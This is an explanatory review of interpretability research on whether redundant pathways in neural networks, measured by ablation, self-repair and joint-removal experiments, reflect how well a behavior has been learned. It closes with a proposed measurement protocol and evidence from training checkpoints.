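# Does causal redundancy inside a neural network track how well-learned a behavior is?

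## What would it mean for a well-learned behavior to be redundant?

An artificial neural network is a program that gets its behavior from training, in which an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. Nobody specifies how the trained network should produce its answers, so researchers who want to find out have to disable parts of it and see what goes wrong. Often little goes wrong, even when the disabled part seemed important.

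One hypothesis links this robustness to learning. It holds that a network develops many parallel pathways for a well-trained behavior, each sufficient on its own, while a marginal behavior depends on a single chain of steps and fails if any step is removed. Having several sufficient pathways, called causal redundancy, would then track how well the network has learned a behavior. If so, a researcher might be able to tell, just by counting pathways, which of a model's dispositions (its tendencies to behave in a certain way across many situations) are hard to remove by further training. Few experiments test this idea directly. Most of the relevant evidence comes from work with other aims, which uses both "redundant" and "well-learned" in several senses.

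### Networks, pathways and ablation

A neural network is made of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier in the network and passes on a single number, its activation. Most of today's language models are transformers, which alternate between blocks of neurons (MLP blocks) and attention heads, units that move information from one position in a text to another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes heads and MLP blocks as communicating through a shared stream, with each reading from the stream and adding its output to it. At the end, the network turns the contents of the stream into a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the token with the highest score is normally chosen.

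A component is any part of this machinery that an experimenter can intervene on separately, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. A pathway is a chain of components through which information about the input reaches the output. A circuit is a sparse set of components and connections that recovers much of the network's performance on a task. One circuit may contain several pathways.

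Ablating a component means overwriting its activity while the network runs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, set units to zero; other experimenters substitute the component's average activity, or its value on a different input. The choice of replacement can determine whether a component appears to matter. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, identified twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's lead for the correct answer by 27%, but replacing their activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The answer depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about the particular city. So the neurons mattered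 to the behavior, but it isn't evident that they lay on a pathway in the sense above.

### Chains, spares and cuts

Suppose a behavior depends on a chain of three components, each feeding the next, with no alternative route. The chain is brittle because losing any one component breaks it. If the network is damaged and each component survives with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chain still works with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

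If the three components are instead arranged in parallel, so that any one of them can do the whole job, the behavior fails only if all three fail. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so the behavior survives with probability 0.999. Using two parallel chains of three helps less. Each chain fails with probability 0.271, so both fail with probability about 0.073, and the behavior survives with probability about 0.927. If the two chains are cross-connected so that each of the three stages has its own spare, the same six components raise the survival probability to 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.970.

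| Arrangement | Components | Probability of working | Minimal joint cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three | 3 | 0.729 | 1 |
| Three parallel single-component routes | 3 | 0.999 | 3 |
| Two separate chains of three | 6 | 0.927 | 2 |
| Three stages, each with a spare | 6 | 0.970 | 2 |
| Three parallel routes into one shared last component | 4 | 0.899 | 1 |

The minimal joint cut is the smallest set of components whose joint removal destroys the behavior. A cut of size one means no redundancy. Its size describes only the worst case. Both six-component arrangements have a minimal cut of two, but removing any of nine of the fifteen possible pairs destroys the behavior in the separate chains, compared with only three of the fifteen in the stages with spares.

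Builders of early computers needed to get dependable behavior out of undependable parts. Von Neumann (1952) treated this problem mathematically in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that appeared in print in 1956. His basic part outputs the majority value of its three inputs. If the part itself errs with probability ε and each input is wrong with probability at most η, the output may be wrong with probability up to ε + 3η, so errors accumulate over a long sequence of steps. If the three inputs are copies of the same message and their errors are independent, the bound drops to ε + 3η². With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.05, the bound drops from 0.16 to 0.0175. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed that enough relays, properly arranged, make a circuit as reliable as desired, however poor the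 individual relays are.

Von Neumann also noticed the problem in the last row of the table. If the output depends on one final neuron, the system cannot be more reliable than that neuron. *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (Shannon, 1958) explains that a majority vote does not solve this, because unreliable parts also have to take the vote. Von Neumann's better remedy was to replace every line with a large bundle of lines, so that the machine would fail only if many components did. This required many extra components. In Shannon's example, 60,000-fold redundancy reduces the error rate of a majority component from one in 200 to about 10⁻²⁰. A trained network may not contain such bundles. If ten routes all converge on one attention head, the minimal joint cut is one, whatever happens upstream. The network's components also may not fail independently, since neurons that read the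 same earlier signal will go wrong together when that signal does.

Finding the minimal joint cut is hard. Sharma (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, studies two closely related notions from neuroscience: vital sets of neurons, whose silencing eliminates a behavior, and degenerate sets, which are enough for the behavior when every other neuron is silent. Sharma proves that finding the vital neurons, or the smallest degenerate sets, is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. This is a worst-case result, but the number of sets to test also grows quickly with their size. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. In practice, an experiment gives an upper bound on the size of the cut. If removing seven components destroys the behavior, the minimal joint cut has at most seven.

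In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They silenced nearly all the other neurons in the six MLP blocks that contain them, then tested all 64 combinations of keeping or silencing the six. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the altered prediction matches the original. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place and between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one removed. Removing a particular pair raised it to 0.65, removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56.

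In the same model, a seven-neuron group that copies names from earlier in the text was far more fragile. Losing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. So a working behavior in a trained model can depend on a group with spare members or on a group that fails when it loses one neuron, and a group can be necessary even if not every member is. Because the surrounding neurons were silent, the experiment measured how well members of a group replace one another. In the intact network, other neurons might also help, including some that change their activity in response to the damage, which is called self-repair.

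### What redundancy is mistaken for

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways that components combine. In an AND gate the receiving component needs all its inputs, in an OR gate any one input is enough, and in an ADDER gate the inputs sum, so each loss weakens the result. A brittle chain behaves like an AND gate, and causal redundancy behaves like an OR gate. In the language models they examined, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function.

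A network can spread information over many components without any of them being spare. If ten components each hold one digit of a ten-digit number, they form a distributed code, but losing any one of them corrupts the number. If each component has a 0.9 probability of surviving, the whole number survives with probability 0.35, far lower than for the chain of three. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this is AND, however widely the code is distributed.

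The literature does not always distinguish the two. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Ablating features tied to the same biological process together had less effect than the sum of the separate ablations. The ratio of the joint effect to that sum fell from 1.0 for single features to 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. The paper interprets this as redundancy and links it to distributed representations. But in a brittle chain, removing either of two links does all the possible damage, so removing both does only half the sum. With two true spares, removing either one does no damage, while removing both does full damage, so the joint effect exceeds the sum. Falling ratios therefore fit a chain, or an effect that has reached its ceiling, at least as well as they fit spare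 copies.

Idle components can also be mistaken for redundancy. Suppose a behavior depends on a chain of ten components in a network of 1,000, and the other 990 play no part in it. Ablating one component at random will leave the behavior intact 99 times out of 100, even though it has no redundancy. This is why Shilov and colleagues also ablated six random neurons as a control. Most predictions barely changed, but that doesn't mean those six neurons were backups for the vowel rule.

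Ablating one component at a time cannot distinguish a backup from a component that does nothing, because both give a result near zero. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a stock example from philosophy in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. A test that removes one rock at a time would find that neither made a difference. Removing the candidate causes together avoids this problem. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model in which one unit distinguished function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating that unit's contribution changed the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat (a unit of prediction error). Removing the same feature from the layer's entire output, and therefore from every unit that carries it, hurt predictions 148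 times as much as removing a random direction of equal size. The model therefore relies on the feature but not on any single unit that carries it. This does not show that any one unit could sustain the behavior alone, since many tiny contributions that add up would produce the same two results.

Pruning, the permanent removal of weights or components, is weaker evidence still. A network full of idle weights would tolerate heavy pruning just as well as a redundant one, though both Mueller and the Geneformer paper cite this tolerance as a sign of redundancy. Finding different circuits for one task does not establish redundancy either. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. The circuits differed in structure but did the same job, and in all but the smallest model, a core common to most of them recovered at least 99% of their performance. Circuits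 that overlap in this way may well share a cut.

### The margin confound

A large margin is the most troublesome of the things that can be mistaken for redundancy. The margin is the network's score for its chosen answer minus its score for the best alternative. Because components add their outputs to a common stream, the margin is roughly the sum of their contributions. Suppose that ten components each add 1 to a score, and the behavior appears whenever the score exceeds 3. The behavior survives the loss of any six components, because the remaining four still supply 4. Losing a seventh lowers the score to 3 and ends the behavior, so the minimal joint cut is seven.

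If training then doubles each contribution, two components are enough to supply 4, so the behavior survives the loss of eight. The minimal joint cut rises to nine, even though training has added no pathway and has only strengthened the same ten components.

More formal measures have the same problem. Before the doubling, the ten components contained two separate groups of four that could each sustain the behavior; afterwards they contain five separate groups of two. Someone counting these groups would conclude that redundancy had more than doubled, but each component's share of the total is still one tenth. Comparing two behaviors therefore means little unless their margins match or the experimenter records damage as a fraction of the starting score instead of as pass or fail. Surplus score may be as good as a spare route for someone who only wants the behavior to survive, but the hypothesis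 is about structure.

A sum can even look like self-repair. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, studies a model in which the sign of a sum of removable terms determines the decision. The paper proves that for some pairs of inputs, deleting any single term leaves the decision unchanged, while replacing any single term with its value from the other input changes it. Suppose there are two terms, and each contributes −1 on the first input and +2 on the second. Deleting either term on the first input changes the score from −2 to −1, so the decision stays the same and both terms look dispensable. Replacing either term with its value from the second input gives −1 + 2 = +1, which flips the decision and makes each term look decisive. An experimenter who saw both results might suspect that the network had compensated for the deletion, even though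 the remaining term stayed at −1.

Yavuz's measurements suggest that the problem arises in practice. One of his two-step questions is "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question he chose twelve neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets, replacing each subset's activations with those from a simpler question, in this case who the main character is. The smallest subset that changed the model's preferred answer from Scar to Simba had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. Such a subset is close to a minimal joint cut among the twelve, except that replacing the activations also pushes the model toward a particular wrong answer.

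When the starting margin was below 4, 13 of 15 cases had two non-overlapping subsets of neurons that could each flip the answer, compared with only 4 of 13 at higher margins. In four further cases, all with margins of at least 4.6, even the full twelve neurons failed to flip the answer. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data and had at most eleven questions per model, so this is a pilot result, though it goes in the direction the arithmetic predicts.

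The same doubt applies to the six neurons for "an". Shilov and colleagues describe them as voting redundantly, with unequal and partly interchangeable contributions. The strongest neuron alone lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, and adding a second lowers it to 0.07. The neurons might be truly redundant, or their contributions might simply add up to well over the threshold. Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had not yet shown truly redundant simultaneous causes in large language models, and that multiple causes in a network will often simply add. The six-neuron group is a better candidate than anything Mueller could cite, but it does not quite settle whether such redundancy occurs in these models.

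### Four senses of "well-learned"

"Well-learned" is just as ambiguous. It can refer to training dose, meaning how often or for how long a network was trained on a behavior. Makou and colleagues used one part of dose when they sorted tokens by how often they occur in The Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. A high dose doesn't guarantee good performance, because a network can train on a hard problem a million times and still get it wrong.

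Accuracy and margin measure how well the network performs now. The margin can keep growing after accuracy reaches 100%. If "well-learned" means a large margin and we measure redundancy by the size of the minimal joint cut, the hypothesis could be true by arithmetic alone, as it was with the ten components.

Another sense contrasts generalization with memorization, which means fitting a training example without relying on patterns it shares with others. Morcos and colleagues showed that networks can differ in this way despite having similar training accuracy. They trained image classifiers on data with varying fractions of shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing. Nearly all the networks reached almost perfect training accuracy, but those trained with shuffled labels were less robust, losing accuracy faster as the experimenters ablated more units.

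Finally, durability is how much further training a behavior withstands before it disappears, and how easily it returns. This is the sense that matters for judging whether a disposition is entrenched. Ablation does not measure durability directly, because it removes chosen components and leaves the weights unchanged, whereas further training changes many weights at once and could weaken every parallel route together.

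A telephone number that appears ten thousand times in the training text has a high dose and probably a high margin, but the network has only memorized it. A grammatical rule that appears in far fewer but more varied sentences may generalize perfectly. The hypothesis could hold in one sense and fail in another. For example, extra practice might raise the margin, and even produce near-copies of existing neurons, called clones, without making the behavior harder to train away.

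## How can redundancy be measured when a network compensates for damage?

Whichever sense of "well-learned" a researcher chooses, testing the hypothesis also requires a measure of redundancy. The natural measure is how much damage an ablation causes, but an important component can look dispensable if other parts of the network compensate for its loss, which is called self-repair. It is also unclear whether those parts are spare pathways or something less interesting.

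### The heads that copy a name

The best-studied case comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They measured the model's margin, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the other name. Over 100,000 such sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

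They traced the behavior to a circuit of 26 heads. Some early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Four later heads pass this information to the last stage, reducing its attention to "John". The last stage consists mainly of three name-mover heads, which copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. Because they attend less to "John", they mostly copy "Mary".

To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that the head outputs a name. Ablating all three name movers reduced the margin by only 5%, whereas it should have ended the behavior if the behavior depended entirely on them.

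A large starting margin cannot explain the 5% drop, because the drop is measured as a share of that margin. Other heads must have been supplying what the name movers no longer did. Wang and colleagues gave the name "backup name movers" to the eight heads with the strongest direct influence after the ablation. In the intact network, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names about equally, one favored the first "John" in the sentence, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

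### The Hydra effect, and repair on ordinary text

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, the random disabling of units that Wang and colleagues suspected of producing the backups. Using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, they compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated, here by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also spoils whatever later layers build on that output.

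McGrath and colleagues found that other attention layers can partly compensate for an ablated one. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 added more to the answer's score than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks also contribute to the compensation. They normally push the top answer's score down, an effect the researchers called erasure, but they push it down less when the attention layer that promoted the answer is gone.

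In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. That figure combines new support with weaker erasure, in proportions that change with depth, so it does not measure spare capacity. At layer 23 of 32, where the compensation was most regular, almost all of it came from weaker erasure.

Ablating a whole layer removes a lot at once, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text, and ran similar tests on other models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

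Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial on average and very noisy. When the same head was ablated, the network might repair little of the damage on one token and overcorrect on another, so that the ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single clean explanation.

One of the mechanisms they found involves no pathway at all. Just before computing its final scores, a transformer divides the contents of its stream by a number proportional to their overall size, an operation called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

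change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributes 0.3, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.306, so the score falls by only 0.106. The 2% rescaling offsets nearly two thirds of the loss. Rushing and Nanda saw this most clearly in the last layer of a small Pythia model, where repair still occurred even though only normalization comes after the head. Averaging over many layers, they estimated that normalization contributes around 30% of a head's direct effect, but warned against treating the figure as precise.

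### Spares or counterweights?

Erasure suggests that the rest of the apparent repair may not be redundancy. In a simple example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds x to a score and a later component reacts by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. By the definition above, 0.7x has been repaired, even though nothing has taken over the lost work. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to small sets of neurons, which differed from prompt to prompt.

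A well-understood component of this kind is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that this head lowers the score of a word that earlier layers are predicting and that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. In the name task, the predicted word is "Mary", which also appears earlier in the sentence, so the head lowers the score of the right answer. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the head suppresses it less.

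That head and a similar one in the next layer accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the name task. McDougall and colleagues found that the backup name movers, unlike these two heads, raise the name's score, and that they draw more information from a name when the name movers have not already copied it. On this account, self-repair in the name task comes both from heads that suppress the name less after damage and from backup heads that help copy it.

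Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent compensation has a single explanation. They think the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the removed signal in the intact network, with a fixed strength, and that ablation lifts this opposition without recruiting any new components.

In their main experiment, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged statements true or false. Each statement was paired with one that differed in a single detail and had the opposite truth value. Much of the verdict depended on one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Replacing the activity of these core neurons with their activity on the paired statement removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the margin. This swap adds the wrong signal as well as removing the right one, so removal alone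 would probably reduce the margin less. The verdict relies heavily on very few neurons but does not depend on them entirely, since nearly half the margin remained after the swap.

Instead of switching the core neurons off, Ahmad and colleagues varied them along a scale that they call dose (it has nothing to do with training dose). Let m be the midpoint between a neuron's activity on a statement and its activity on the twin, and let Δ be the activity on the twin minus the activity on the statement. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives it the dose

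λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal activity and −1 is its activity on the twin. At 0 the neuron sits halfway and carries no information about which statement the model has read. At each dose they measured how much a later component r contributed to the right verdict, and found that the contribution roughly followed a straight line, which they call the affine law:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

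Here "own" is what the component contributes at the neutral dose, and γ is the strength of its coupling to the core. A component with negative γ is called a counterweight, because it contributes less as the core's signal gets stronger. A component with positive γ contributes more and is called a relay. The test covered 81 components, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The slope differed reliably from zero in 68 of them, 52 counterweights and 16 relays.

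If a spare component switches on only when the main signal is lost, its response should stay flat over some range of doses and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to the responses at three doses and used them to predict the responses at two doses in between. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This counts against a sharp switch at one common dose, but it doesn't show that the response is linear, since they also report that a gentle curve fitted the extra doses considerably better. Each point is also an average over roughly 500 pairs of statements, so if a component switched on abruptly but at different doses for different statements, the average would still look like a slope.

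They then returned to the name task in GPT-2 small, varying two of the three name movers. Of the ten heads in later layers, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.886, seven times as steep as the next. Of the seven heads they list as backups, five had small but reliable negative slopes and two did not respond measurably.

A negative slope doesn't establish whether a backup component is a spare. That depends on whether the component helps or hinders once the main signal is gone, which is given by the sign of "own" in the affine law. "Own" is negative for the four counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues feature, one per model. The counterweight in Qwen contributes about −2.9 with the core intact and about −1.8 at the neutral dose. It still opposes the right verdict at the neutral dose, only less strongly, so it doesn't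 provide an alternative route to that verdict.

The backup name movers, by contrast, supported the right answer before the name movers were ablated and supported it more strongly afterwards. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that ablating the name movers raised the direct contribution of the eight documented backups to the margin from +0.57 to +1.68, while the margin itself fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When they then held the backups at their original activity, so that the backups could not compensate, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Rushing and Nanda add that the backup heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text with nothing ablated, and that they start copying names in the name task when given the input that the name movers normally receive.

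Ahmad and colleagues are probably right that much self-repair is a graded response already present in the intact network. They make a good case that it involves no spare pathway for the featured neurons in the true/false task. For the name task, their account describes how the backups respond but doesn't show that they aren't backups. They studied one main task, measured it at a single token, and selected components for their recognizable vocabulary. They also say that nothing in their results rules out a component that stays inactive until an ablation turns it on.

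### Removing components together

A silent spare of that kind is invisible to single ablations, and Gong and colleagues prove that other measurements on the intact network can miss it as well. Let q be 1 when the main pathway is present and 0 when it is gone, let b be the activity of a backup, and suppose that the output depends on

q + (1 − q)b.

When q = 1, the backup drops out of the formula, so neither ablating it nor slightly changing its activity affects the output. Both tests give the same result as they would for a component with no role. When q = 0, the output is b and depends entirely on the backup.

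Conditional co-ablation starts with a main set of components that the researcher already knows about. The researcher ablates each remaining component twice, once with the main set in place and once with it removed, and ranks the components by how much their effect grows when the main set is removed. In the name task, the main set was the three name movers, which left 141 heads to rank, including eight documented backups. Both methods were scored by the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.94 and single ablation scored 0.60.

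Both the subtraction and the choice of main set affected the score. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave 0.76, because some heads matter whether or not the main set is removed. Gong and colleagues also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Removing these sets instead gave an average score of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. So the backups compensate for the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than for damage in general.

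The method works less well for detecting backups in general. Only four of the eight documented backups were among its top eight heads. Its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, which covered several kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires someone to have already found the main set.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) shows how large the gap can be between removing components one at a time and removing them together. Ye trained ten small transformers, each with 16 attention heads and four MLP blocks, to sort lists of numbers, and tested them on longer lists than they had trained on. Some components ranked high by gradient (how sensitive the model's error is to small changes in their weights) but did little damage when removed alone. Removing one of these lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage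 points on average, while removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

Ye describes this as 14 times what the single removals predict, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average single loss, not with the sum of the single losses. The joint loss is still larger than that sum. The class averaged 3.5 heads per network, and even if it also included all four MLP blocks, the single losses would add up to only about 23 points. The ten networks varied widely, though. The joint loss ranged from 10 to 73 points, and in one network, removing components individually caused an average loss of 9 points each, while removing them together caused a loss of only 14, less than two average single losses combined.

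### How to read an interaction

Let D(A) be the loss of score from removing component A, D(B) the loss from removing B, and D(A,B) the loss from removing both. The interaction is D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B). The simplest arrangements give the following values.

| Arrangement | D(A) | D(B) | D(A,B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, either one sufficient | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Two links of one chain | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
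| Two contributions that add | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A source (A) and its brake (B) | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | +0.7 |

Removing parallel copies together therefore does more damage than the sum of their separate removals, while removing links of one chain together does less. The last row is Rushing and Nanda's example with x = 1. Removing the brake raises the score, so its damage is negative and the interaction is positive even though there is no spare. Unlike a spare, a brake improves the score when removed alone, and removing both components does no more harm than removing the source alone.

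Thresholds can also produce a positive interaction. When the starting margin is large and the result is scored as pass or fail, components that each simply add to the margin look like spares for one another. This is a problem for the sorting experiment, which counted a list as correct only if every number was in its place. The components may have been compensating for one another, as Ye concludes, or each may have added a little to margins large enough to withstand the loss of one component but not several. The name task is better evidence because Gong and colleagues scored it by the margin itself. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing them separately did in total.

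Measuring only pairs of components can miss redundancy. If three components can each do the whole job, removing any two does no damage, so every pairwise interaction is zero and only removing all three reveals the redundancy. Gong and colleagues show that the change in a component's effect after removing a main set equals the sum of its interactions with every subset of that set, so conditional co-ablation captures the higher-order interactions without measuring each one. In the name task, the pairwise interactions alone already gave a score of 0.93.

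*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* reads a shortfall as redundancy. It reports three-way ablations for eight triplets of features in Geneformer, with 200 cells for each triplet. Out of 5,000 measured effects on later features, the joint effect fell short of the sum in 4,703 cases, matched it in 290 and exceeded it in seven. The paper takes the near absence of excess to mean that the model has no logic gates requiring several features at once. The table gives the opposite reading, because features that must all be present produce a shortfall, while interchangeable copies produce an excess.

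The measured ratios of joint effect to summed effects were 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets. These lie between simple addition, which would give 1, and a pure chain, which would give 0.5 for pairs and 0.33 for triplets, so the triplets are not pure chains. One triplet combined features from two different biological processes, and its ratio was 0.56, about as low as the rest. If the shortfall came from features holding copies of the same information, this triplet should have had a higher ratio, though a single triplet is weak evidence. The experiment also recorded changes in later features rather than in the model's predictions, so it could not test whether any behavior survived. These ratios are therefore not a reason to think Geneformer is redundant, though it may well be.

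### A measurement protocol

None of these experiments compared a well-learned behavior with a marginal one, which is the comparison needed to test the hypothesis. An experiment that made this comparison and accounted for self-repair would go roughly as follows.

1. Choose a continuous score, such as the margin, and match the starting margins of the two behaviors. If the margins on well-practiced sentences are mostly around 4 and those on rare ones around 1, use the examples from each group that fall in the same range. Report the damage as a share of the starting margin, and report separately how often the answer changes.

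2. Choose the replacement value to remove the relevant information and as little else as possible. Zero is often a poor choice. Suppose a neuron's activity is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false twin, so that the midpoint is 3. By Ahmad and colleagues' formula, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −3 on the true statement, far beyond the twin's own value, and +3 on the false one, where it exaggerates the normal signal. Averages are safer but not safe. In the name task, an average value put one of the name movers outside its natural range for 40% of sentence pairs. Where each input has a twin, the midpoint is the cleanest option. Otherwise, an average over matched inputs that lack the critical information, like Wang and colleagues' sentences with unrelated names, is a reasonable substitute. It is worth repeating the experiment with a second replacement value, and once with the normalization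 held fixed. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth.

3. Remove components jointly, and search for damaging sets instead of only sampling them. Remove the components that matter most, rank the remaining ones again with those gone, and continue until the behavior fails. The number removed is an upper bound on the minimal joint cut. Random sampling can give false comfort here. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit tracked the full model well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. A step-by-step search for the worst case then found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original margin.

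4. For every set, remove control sets as well. Random sets of the same size show how much damage the behavior suffers from any removal that large. Sets matched for depth and total damage, like the 16 that Gong and colleagues used, are a stricter control, because they show whether the compensation belongs to the pathway in question. Several random sets are necessary, since their effects vary widely.

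5. Find out what is doing the compensating. After removing the main set, hold each candidate at its original activity and see how much further the score falls. Then check whether the candidate raises or lowers the score with the main set gone. If it still lowers the score, it is a brake, and it should not count as a pathway however much of the loss it appears to repair.

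## Does redundancy grow as training continues?

If practice builds spare pathways, a network should become more redundant the longer it trains. Researchers can test this by saving copies of the network, called checkpoints, at different points in training and damaging each one in the same way. One group did roughly this with image classifiers.

### Clones in the last layer

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, studied the last hidden layer, whose neurons feed directly into the score for each class. They kept a random subset of these neurons, set the others to zero and counted the network's mistakes without retraining it. They did this for 500 random subsets of each size. One of their networks had 512 neurons in this layer and classified CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

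With few neurons left, the network did badly and every extra neuron helped a great deal. Above a critical size, a subset of n neurons did about as well as a whole network trained with only n neurons in that layer. Its excess error (the error above that of 20 of the widest networks averaged together) shrank in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging independent noisy measurements of one quantity reduces error at the same rate, with four times as many measurements halving it. Doimo and colleagues therefore think that extra neurons beyond the critical size measure the same features again instead of adding new ones. They call a subset above the critical size a clone.

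Three signs identify a group of neurons as a clone: the group classifies almost every training image correctly on its own, a linear formula can reconstruct the whole layer's activity from it almost perfectly, and the small reconstruction errors are uncorrelated from neuron to neuron. A smaller group misses whole features, so the errors are correlated across the neurons that carry them. On CIFAR-10, a clone took about 100 neurons, so the layer of 512 held roughly five. A layer of the same size held about ten clones when the task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a layer of 1,024 held about five.

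This is a form of causal redundancy, since the network could lose four fifths of the layer and still get its training images right. The result doesn't give the minimal joint cut, because the subsets were random. The copies all sit at the end of the network and read the same earlier layers, so a failure in those layers could disable all of them.

The rest of the network also determines whether the copies form. Doimo and colleagues widened only the last layer of a narrow network, and its test error did not improve. When they widened the earlier layers and kept the last one at 128 neurons, 16 of those neurons, chosen at random, were enough to fit the training images.

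### Two phases of training

To see when clones appear, Doimo and colleagues tracked one network over 200 epochs (passes through the CIFAR-10 training images). The reconstruction errors became steadily less correlated for about the first 160 epochs, most clearly for subsets of more than 64 neurons. At about epoch 160, the full network stopped making mistakes on the training images.

When the full network stopped making errors on the training images, subsets of its neurons still made some. At epoch 150, a subset of 64 neurons misclassified training images about as often as the full network misclassified new ones. Over the 20 epochs after the full network reached zero training error, subsets of 128 and 256 neurons reached zero as well, while subsets of 64 leveled off. The full network also got slightly better at classifying new images until about epoch 180. A network trained on CIFAR-100 behaved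 similarly. Its larger subsets fell below 0.5% training error between epochs 150 and 185, while the full network stayed under 0.1% throughout.

More training made the behavior less dependent on any particular neurons even after it was perfect by the usual measure, which seems to fit the hypothesis. But the late improvement was in a pass-or-fail score, which wider margins alone could explain, and the correlation between reconstruction errors barely changed after epoch 160. The evidence that neurons became more like independent copies comes from the earlier phase, when the network was still learning the task.

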